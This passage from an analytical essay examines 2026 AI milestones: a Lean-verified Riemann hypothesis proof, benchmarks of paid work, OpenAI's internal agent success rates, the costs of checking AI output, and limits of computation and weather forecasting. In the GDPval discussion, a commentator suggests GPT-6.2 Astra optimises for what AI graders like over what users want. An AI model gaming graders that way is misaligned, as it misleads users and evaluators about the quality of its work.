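The size of the release also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. If each of the 722 papers solved one problem, the model's success rate would be 72% if it had attempted 1,000 problems, but 0.7% if it had attempted 100,000. The rate matters little to a mathematician who just wants the theorems, but a great deal to someone deciding whether to rely on the model for a particular problem.

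### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. Below a trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the usual estimate is too high by about 38,000, or one part in a million. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected the size of such errors to the zeta function, which for large enough s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

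The input s can be a complex number, which has two parts and corresponds to a point on a plane. Riemann extended the function to the rest of the plane and conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only at points whose first part is one half. If he was right, the error in the count of primes up to a given number never grows much faster than the square root of that number, which for a trillion is a million. Computers had confirmed the conjecture for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

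One of OpenAI's October papers proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the first part of every zero stays below some fixed number less than 1. Human experts have worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The paper was 49 pages long, but within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

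On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had found it with Claude, and he published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no conventional paper. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. Many other theorems depend on this generalised version.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises Alpöge's account of the argument. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says a chain of mathematical transformations can take its place, and that Claude determined the chain's length. By his account, he chose the approach and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He says he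 isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied.

### What a Lean check guarantees

Lean passes every proof to a small program called the kernel, which applies fixed rules of logic and rejects any step that doesn't follow. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms. This is true whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and no matter how many failed attempts came first.

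The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians intended. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove that version, but a mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it even though it isn't the intended theorem.

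Buzzard recommends four tests. The day after Alpöge's announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reported that the proof had passed all four. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.

| Test | Error it can catch | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | A proof of a different claim | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib |
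| Does the code compile? | Missing or broken parts | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Altered definitions behind a familiar name | Two comparison programs found an exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | A fault in one checker | Several independent checkers accepted it |

Using several checkers helps because checkers written separately, in different programming languages, are unlikely to share a bug. If two checkers each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a certain error, the chance that both would miss it would be one in a million. A flaw in Lean's underlying logic could affect all the checkers, but two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

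Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. A Lean file can assume the claim it is supposed to prove, so he looked for added axioms and found only Lean's three standard ones. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it.

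James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told *The New York Times* that he was 98% or 99% certain the proof was correct. After these checks, an error in the logic would be very surprising.

Formal checking is less conclusive when the statement is complicated. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file containing its statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those definitions carefully. For a theorem like that, people still need weeks of reading to establish what the computer has proved.

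A correct proof can also leave mathematicians without an explanation. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes an expert who said Alpöge's note "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made the claim worth taking seriously. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but its central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. The Lean code proves the inequality, so the theorem holds, but nobody has yet published a complete argument that a person could follow.

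### How new are the results?

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, prominent critics of the AI industry, argue that companies overstate how novel their systems' output is. In a 2021 paper with two colleagues, they called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together pieces of its training text without reference to meaning.

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the public list of those problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. The literature search was useful, but people had already solved the problems.

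In 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The proof has 13 million lines of code and about 30,000 intermediate theorems. Buzzard had a five-year grant to do the same job. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, and Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from the new one. The result does show that AI agents can carry out a huge technical task when an exact checker catches their mistakes.

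The later results are much harder to explain as retrieval. No published proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for Claude to find. Alessandro Maria Masullo may have been close, since he had written a 900-page draft without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made Masullo's work public. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* notes that substantive gaps remain in Masullo's work.

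Gebru and Bender's objection is stronger when it concerns methods. In March 2026, Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that had never been connected. Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's deep search in chess. Zador says he isn't a mathematician, and a program produced his map of the proof. He leaves open Tao's other possibility, and Alpöge's account of extending Stepanov's idea to the whole numbers sounds more like such a connection.

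The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." The Lean and Mathlib communities, by contrast, look forward to explanations of the proof's new ideas. Neither view can be tested properly until someone writes the argument out. The half-page version of the quasi-Riemann proof suggests that people can extract ideas from these proofs, though the Riemann argument is far longer.

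How much people contributed varies from one result to another, and bylines don't reliably show it. OpenAI has signed most of its recent papers as a company, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Quanta Magazine credited AI with the Navier–Stokes result in the headline of *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but credited mathematicians at OpenAI in the summary beneath it. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, observed that the unit distance solution used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, but he didn't think any person should get credit for the solution itself.

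Quanta considers the Riemann proof unusual among recent results because it seems to have needed the expertise of Alpöge, who guided the model. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, he has a doctorate from Princeton and said after graduating from Harvard that he dreamed of solving this problem. His announcement didn't say which version of Claude he used. The proof is good evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weak evidence of what the model would have done alone.

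Anthropic could measure the difference by giving the same model the same amount of computation on several open problems under three conditions: no guidance, guidance from a competent mathematician in another field, and guidance from a specialist. If only the runs with a specialist succeeded, much of the success would be due to the specialist's choice of approach. The model must not have already seen solutions to the problems, so the Riemann hypothesis itself could no longer be used.

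### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Mathematics suits AI systems because a program can check a proof exactly and discard the failed attempts. Suppose one candidate answer in a hundred is right. A model then needs about 300 candidates for a 95% chance of producing at least one right answer. If a program takes five minutes to check each candidate, one computer can check all 300 in about a day. A laboratory that needs two weeks per test and can run ten tests at once would take more than a year to test the same number.

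The newest claims fit this pattern. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, a humorous newsletter by The Random Archivist, lists several from late November. OpenAI claims to have found the exact theoretical exponent of matrix multiplication, which determines how quickly the work of multiplying two tables of numbers must grow as the tables get larger. A paper credited to Claude claims to settle a 1979 conjecture about which formulas are hard to compute. Both claims are in theoretical computer science, which also advances by proof, so even if correct they would show little about experimental fields.

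Defector reports that many physicists now hand serious work to AI, but that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This one failure is weak evidence of a limit on what AI can do, because physicists have also failed to solve the problem for decades. A more general difficulty is that several theories may be mathematically sound, and only an experiment can show which one describes the world.

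A discovery is harder to assess without a proof, as a case from biology shows. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*The New York Times*, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Laboratories can test whether the enzymes work as described, but to learn what Claude added, someone would have to compare the group's earlier findings with the records of what its members told the model and what the model proposed in reply.

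Open problems in mathematics are also questions that someone has already asked. A mathematician writing in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* cites compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets a modern MRI scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. The people who developed it first had to suspect that most of the measurements were unnecessary. He believes that current AI could have sped up the later work but wouldn't have known to ask the question. He doesn't test this, and neither do the 2026 results, since people had posed the famous problems long before a model tried them.

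Biologists could get clearer evidence by using a fixed list of problems, as Epoch AI's Erdős test does. A developer might publish a model's predictions for 100 enzymes of unknown function, the cost of producing them, and everything people told the model, all before any laboratory tests the enzymes. Independent laboratories would then test all 100, and specialists would make their own predictions for comparison. If the model got 40 right and the specialists got 15, that would be strong evidence of discovery outside mathematics, even though each prediction would be far less impressive than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

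## Do the gains carry over to real work and new applications?

A model can become far better at mathematics and programming tests without improving as much at the work employers pay for. Much of that work lacks the exact question and recognisable correct answer that a famous open problem in mathematics has. For example, a lawyer may have to search a client's files to find out what the question is, and two partners at the same firm may disagree about whether the finished memo is good.

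### Three tests of paid work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, tests models on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote based on their own work. The model gets a request and the files it needs, and produces a document, spreadsheet or similar piece of work. Another professional compares the result with a person's version without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model won or tied just under half of these comparisons.

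A month later, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as product animations and architectural drawings. Graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects. The two tests used models of the same generation, so nearly all the difference between their scores must come from the tests.

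The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx on 2 November 2026. According to Under30CEO, a website for company founders, the benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, biology, trading, software, law and finance. Each task takes place in a simulated workplace, usually with an eight-hour limit. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%.

| Test | Source of the tasks | What the model is given | Marking | Best score |
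|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals, from their own work | A request and the files it needs | Comparison with a person's work | Just under 50% (September 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Completed freelance projects | The client's brief and files | Would a client accept it? | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| GDPx | 14 specialist partners | A simulated workplace to search | Pass or fail | 12% (November 2026) |

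The most important difference between GDPval and GDPx is that GDPx requires the model to find the relevant information itself. SemiAnalysis argues that GDPval gives the model every detail it needs, whereas gathering context is a large part of a real job. In one GDPx task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts among roughly 2,000 files. If the answer depends on ten facts and the model has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it will find all ten only about 11% of the time, so it would fail most such tasks even if its reports were otherwise flawless.

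The scores also mean different things. On GDPval, 50% means that graders like the model's work about as much as a professional's, so another professional of equal skill would also score about 50%. On a test marked pass or fail, 50% means that half the work is unacceptable. A model that matches professionals on GDPval could still score badly on a pass-or-fail test if professionals often fall short of the required standard. The 12% on GDPx would be easier to interpret alongside the scores of people working under the same limits.

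Inconsistent graders push GDPval's scores towards 50%. SemiAnalysis points out that GDPval's human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a core subset of the tasks. If every comparison had a winner and the graders' errors were independent, each grader would pick the better work about 82% of the time. A model whose work was really better on 20% of tasks would then win about 31% of the comparisons, and one that was better on 80% would win only 69%. These errors raise weak models' scores and make later improvements look smaller than they are.

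The mix of fields has a limited effect on GDPx's overall score. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, but these are only two of eleven equally weighted fields. A model that averaged 12% overall with zeros in both would average less than 15% on the other nine. SemiAnalysis also found that safety filters, which block requests that look dangerous, lowered some models' scores in computer security, biology and alignment, so part of the low total reflects what companies allow their models to do.

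OpenAI now uses a second version of GDPval internally, and it appears in the launch charts for GPT-6.2, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The test can help OpenAI track its own models, but outsiders can't rerun it. thezvi also warns that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. If he is right, any test of office work that relies on AI graders will overstate how useful the model is to clients.

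### Inside OpenAI

Companies that use their own models every day also have evidence from tasks that their staff chose because they needed the work done. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks had risen between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The lengths are estimates of how long the work would take a human, and the rates count only tasks that the agents completed without human help.

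The rates vary greatly by type of work. This table combines figures from OpenAI, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broad categories and others are single activities, so they may overlap.

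| Kind of work, August to October 2026 | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 25% |

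The lowest figure is for programming, where models do best in benchmarks. One likely reason is that this code has to fit into a large existing system and run very efficiently, while a typical benchmark task is self-contained.

The wide variation also makes the rise from 23% to 46% harder to interpret. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If they had started by assigning only serving-code tasks and later made monitoring 39% of the assignments, the overall rate would have risen from 25% to 46% even if the agents hadn't improved. A shift that extreme is unlikely, but OpenAI's earlier report, from September, found especially notable growth between January and August in technical help and monitoring, the two activities at which agents succeed most often. A change in the mix of tasks therefore probably explains some of the rise.

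The September report also found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which has the opposite effect. Two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty, so as researchers delegate harder tasks, the success rate will understate the agents' progress. OpenAI could separate these effects by saving a few hundred requests from March, along with the code as it was then, and having each new model attempt them.

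The way OpenAI measured success adds another uncertainty. For the September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 40 out of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Success is probably hardest to establish on tasks that require judgment, so the exclusions may make the remaining tasks more like those in a benchmark. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison.

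Counting only unaided successes leaves out much of the agents' usefulness. In the September data, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. An engineer who answers one question from an agent and gets six hours of work done in return has saved most of a workday.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes a poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. These researchers are unusually skilled users and work for the company that makes the model, so their preference is weak evidence of how much an accountant would gain.

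### Are benchmark horizons thirty times too long?

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares these company records with the task lengths that benchmarks suggest. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The benchmark-based estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

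The table below gives a rough check based on OpenAI's two published bands. It uses METR's logistic curve and treats the bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

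The October estimate matches Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by coincidence, because he had adjusted his figure upwards to allow for faulty requests and tools. The table also fits his claim that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which means it doubled about every five months, only a little slower than on METR's tasks. So whether real work is falling far behind the benchmarks depends on which success rate is used.

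The 80% figures are also much less certain, because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two bands. If the October success rate on two- to four-hour tasks had been 48% instead of 46%, the estimated 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes instead of 16. Naam had more of OpenAI's data than these four numbers, but any estimate of an 80% horizon is sensitive to small errors when the curve is this flat.

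Part of the gap exists because METR times outsiders, who take longer than an expert on the project. Even a full tenfold correction for this would leave the benchmark estimates three to four times as long as the results from real work.

Unclear or impossible requests could account for much of what remains. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but a busy researcher may ask for something impossible or leave out a crucial detail. These requests can greatly shorten a model's 80% horizon. For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of 35 minutes on clear tasks. If 15% of its requests are impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on tasks of up to about five minutes. Its 80% horizon falls to a seventh of its former length, while its 50% horizon falls only from 4 hours to 2.4 hours.

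Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this effect and for errors in the agents' tools. He reports that uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change his main conclusions. But the example shows that a reader who thinks he has allowed for too few faulty requests can get a much smaller gap from the same data.

The benchmark horizons are uncertain too, because Naam infers them from scores on a capability index. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure. A tenfold correction for expert time would shrink that gap to a factor of 1.5. This comparison understates the gap, since Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI was using in October and a newer model would have a longer horizon. Still, it suggests that inferring horizons from index scores adds to the gap.

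The choice of tasks probably explains much of the rest. METR acknowledges that its original tasks don't involve working with others and that mistakes in them rarely have consequences, as Witkin emphasised. Researchers at OpenAI pick tasks because they need the results, and may do the quick, easy ones themselves. Naam has good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do unaided on everyday research work. His multiples of 33 and 41 are much less certain. Neither is evidence that progress on benchmarks fails to carry over, since success on the real tasks roughly doubled in seven months.

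Performance also varies widely between tasks within the same companies, which a single horizon doesn't show. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. These projects included rewriting an existing program and finding security flaws. The agents did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment or anticipating an adversary. An average horizon of 16 minutes would badly mislead a manager who wants to move an old program to a new language, because agents can check their work against thousands of tests drawn from the old program's behaviour.

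### Tasks that depend on judgment

In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published results that include tasks that can't be checked automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. These skills matter for automating AI research, which requires deciding what is worth measuring and which arguments are sound.

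Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 produce evaluation designs that METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The two findings on evaluation design can both be true if METR's bar marks a competent attempt, since a competent design may still not be useful.

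On that reading, the models improved noticeably over the year, but the improvement had no practical value yet. A quality score can detect such progress long before a count of useful designs does. The count is also weak evidence unless the sample is large. If METR's staff had scored 20 designs and found none useful, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

Scoring arguments is also hard because it is unclear what counts as a right answer. If two philosophers agree on 70% of arguments, a model that agrees with one of them 65% of the time is almost as good as a second philosopher. If they agree on 95%, the same model is much worse than a second philosopher. Human performance is therefore a more sensible standard than a perfect score, and a model that falls short of human performance has a real weakness. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to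 establish.

OpenAI's interviews with its researchers provide similar evidence. The researchers credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections by a small group, and people may underrate a tool's contribution, or overrate it if their employer sells the tool.

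According to TechRadar, the same report found that agents struggle to plan experiments and write high-quality software, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. thezvi similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's view of one model, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative. Because of both weaknesses, a client would have to spend more time checking the work.

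### When does a better model open an application?

The cost of checking helps explain why a gain in capability sometimes makes a new use worthwhile and sometimes changes nothing. Let a be the cost of one AI attempt, v the cost of checking the result, and p the chance that the result is acceptable. If a customer keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, the average number of attempts is 1/p, so

cost of an accepted result = (a + v) / p

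With a = $10 and v = $50, an accepted result costs $300 when p is 20% and $75 when p is 80%. A person who charges $200 for the same job is cheaper than the model in the first case but not in the second. The model and the person cost the same when p is 30% (60/200). Someone choosing on cost would therefore still hire the person if p rose from 5% to 25%, but would switch to the model if p rose from 25% to 35%.

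Here is the cost of an accepted result with cheaper attempts, and with more expensive checks:

| Success rate | Attempt $10, check $50 | Attempt $1, check $50 | Attempt $10, check $180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $300 | $255 | $950 |
| 50% | $120 | $102 | $380 |
| 80% | $75 | $64 | $238 |
| 100% | $60 | $51 | $190 |

Making attempts ten times cheaper barely helps, because most of the money goes on checking. When a check costs $180, even a perfect model saves the customer only $10. Checking is often expensive for judgment tasks, since properly verifying a legal opinion may mean reading most of the same cases as the person who wrote it. In software, by contrast, a good set of tests can check a change for almost nothing.

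A very reliable model might also need less checking. If the customer trusts the model enough to check one result in ten, at $180 per check, checking costs an average of $18 per result and the total falls to $28, plus the cost of any missed errors. This may save the most money, but the customer needs a long record of good results before taking the risk.

The formula applies only if every attempt has the same chance of success. If a model can always do half the jobs and never do the rest, retrying a failed job never works. The customer would do better to try once and hire the person if the model fails, which costs $60 + (1 − p) × $200 on average. That is $220 when p is 20% and $100 when p is 80%. The break-even point is still 30%.

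The break-even calculation also assumes that the check catches every bad result. If a tenth of the bad ones get through, 29% of accepted results are wrong when the success rate p is 20%, compared with 2.4% when p is 80%. Higher capability therefore has a second benefit, since it leaves fewer bad results for the checker to miss. The assumption that failed attempts do no harm is safe for a draft letter but not for an agent with access to a company's customer database. The calculation also assumes that delay does no harm and that the $200 paid to a person buys an acceptable result that needs no checking. If people's work also needs a $50 check and 5% of it is unacceptable, the human price rises to about $263 and the break-even success rate falls to 23%.

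Comparing the model with a person shows when AI can take over work that someone already does, but new applications are often jobs that nobody did because they cost more than they were worth. Suppose a shop owner would save $100 by having every supplier's invoice compared with its contract. She won't pay a person $200 to do it, but she would pay $75 for AI to do it. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* similarly argues that businesses can now fix processes that once took too much specialist time. OpenAI profits when customers believe this, so customers' spending and results are better evidence than its claim.

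### What has happened in software

OpenAI's figures show how the condition could apply to its own research. In October, the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. If both figures describe a typical researcher, an hour of agent time costs roughly $50. As an example, a researcher whose time is worth $150 an hour might need three hours for a task that an agent attempts in one, and half an hour to check the result. The attempt and the check would then cost $125 together, compared with $450 for the researcher to do the task.

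At March's 23% success rate, an accepted result would have cost $543, more than paying the researcher to do the task. At October's 46%, it would cost $272. On these assumptions, delegating a typical task became worthwhile between March and October, when the success rate passed 28%. Delegating code that serves models would still not be worthwhile, because a 25% success rate means a cost of $500. Monitoring, at 79%, would cost only $158. If checking took an hour and a half, the cost at 46% would rise to about $600, and the researcher would again be cheaper.

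METR has measured something similar on a task where progress is incremental. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR used contributors' accounts and an AI model's estimates to put the human effort at about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of those hours went to ideas that didn't work. METR's comparison is fair in this respect because it includes failures on both sides.

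Six models then worked on the task with up to $10,000 per run. METR checked the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found no real progress. The later GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved the result by about 1% and 1.5%. Expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the best of these models was worth using for a small gain but not for a large one. The starting point was hard to improve on because contributors had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, although many weren't very original.

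This kind of task shows a limit of the simple formula, in which p stays the same however many results someone buys. In research, each improvement is usually harder to find than the last, so a second 1% improvement can cost much more than the first, even with the same agent.

Outside OpenAI, the clearest change is in what people ask agents to do. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. This is good evidence that people now find longer tasks worth trying. However, it doesn't show how many of those tasks succeeded, and most of the researchers work for OpenAI.

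The paper also reports that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. These figures don't measure productivity, because an agent that writes ten drafts and throws nine away produces ten times as many tokens as one that gets the first draft right.

A better measure is how much finished software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools led to far more coding activity but a smaller rise in releases. One would expect this if writing code is only part of the work. Suppose programming takes 40% of the time needed for a release, while deciding what to build, reviewing changes and talking to users take the other 60%. If AI makes programming five times as fast, the release takes 68% of its former time and the team can produce 47% more releases.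 Even if programming took no time, the team could produce only 67% more.

The gap between activity and releases could also have less discouraging causes. Programmers may use AI to fix old faults or improve tests, which makes a product better without adding a release. They may also write small programs for themselves that they never publish. A count of public releases would exclude these programs, even though they might be the kind of new application forecasters have in mind, since nobody would have hired a programmer to write them.

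## Which problems might greater capability leave unsolved?

Better models could remove many of the weaknesses that make today's agents unreliable at work, but other obstacles might remain however capable the models become. A problem may have no general solution method, or it may involve a system that magnifies tiny errors. An answer may depend on facts that nobody has collected. Even where progress is possible, each discovery may take more effort than the last.

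### The limits of computation

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had written such a program, H. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". If the programmer gives D its own text, H's answer about D will be wrong either way, so H can't exist.

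It has been proved that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Greater capability won't change that, but the proof doesn't rule out methods that work for many programs. A person can easily see that a loop counting from 1 to 10 will stop, and software can establish the same for many much larger programs.

Other problems have a method that always works but takes too long. A charity deciding which of n projects to fund makes n yes-or-no choices, which gives 2^n possible combinations. With 60 projects, a computer that checks a billion combinations a second would need about 37 years to check them all. The charity could consider 61 projects in the same time with double the computing power, and about 80 with a million times the power.

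That arithmetic is certain, but it applies only to checking every combination. Suppose an organiser has to divide 60 people between two buses so that nobody travels with someone they dislike. There are again 2^60 ways to divide them, yet the organiser needs only a few minutes. She puts one person on the first bus, everyone in conflict with that person on the second, everyone in conflict with those people on the first, and so on until she has placed everyone or found a clash. With three buses, nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of dislikes. Most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved it.

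Problems that are hard in the worst case can be manageable in the cases people meet in practice. In 2006, David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest, although no computer could have checked every route. Codes are an exception because their designers choose keys at random to make typical cases as hard as possible. For most other problems, the computation needed for an exhaustive search is a poor guide to what a more capable system could do, because such a system might find a better method.

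### Weather and other chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to different outcomes. If the error in a weather forecast starts at size e and doubles every two days, it reaches size E after

t = 2 × log₂(E / e) days

Measurements that are ten times more precise divide e by ten, which extends the forecast by 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. The gain may be smaller in the real atmosphere. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storms. Better measurements leave errors only in the small, fast-growing features, so each improvement gains less time than the one before. For illustration, the last column of this table assumes that each improvement gains half as much time as the one before.

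| Improvement in precision | Extra days if errors always double every two days | Extra days if each tenfold improvement gains half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 100 times | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 times | 19.9 | 11.6 |
| 1,000,000 times | 39.9 | 13.1 |

In the last column, no improvement could ever add more than 13.3 days.

Mathematicians have proved that errors grow exponentially in some simple systems of equations, but the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts is less well established. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) traces the limit to work by Jule Charney and colleagues in the 1960s. The limit is an extrapolation from their findings.

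AI weather models learn from past weather records instead of solving the physical equations, and have improved forecasts within the two-week limit. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues reported in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024) that Google DeepMind's GenCast outperformed the leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 measures of forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

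*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* reports skilful weather predictions at least 33 days ahead. These were hindcasts, or predictions of past weather, and the researchers adjusted the starting conditions until the prediction matched what followed. A forecaster can't do that for weather that hasn't happened yet. When the researchers gave the adjusted conditions to a different weather model, its predictions improved less than the first model's had, so some of the adjustments had probably compensated for errors in the first model.

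*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that some earlier AI models, including Aurora, didn't produce the rapid growth that tiny errors should cause. It tests four newer models and concludes that future ones need better physical constraints. A model that lets small errors fade will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The 33-day result shows that better starting conditions could help a great deal, but it is therefore weak evidence that anyone can forecast a particular day's weather a month ahead.

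We can still answer many useful questions about chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast the dates of next year's storms, but engineers can estimate how often severe storms will occur and design drains accordingly.

### Answers that need an experiment

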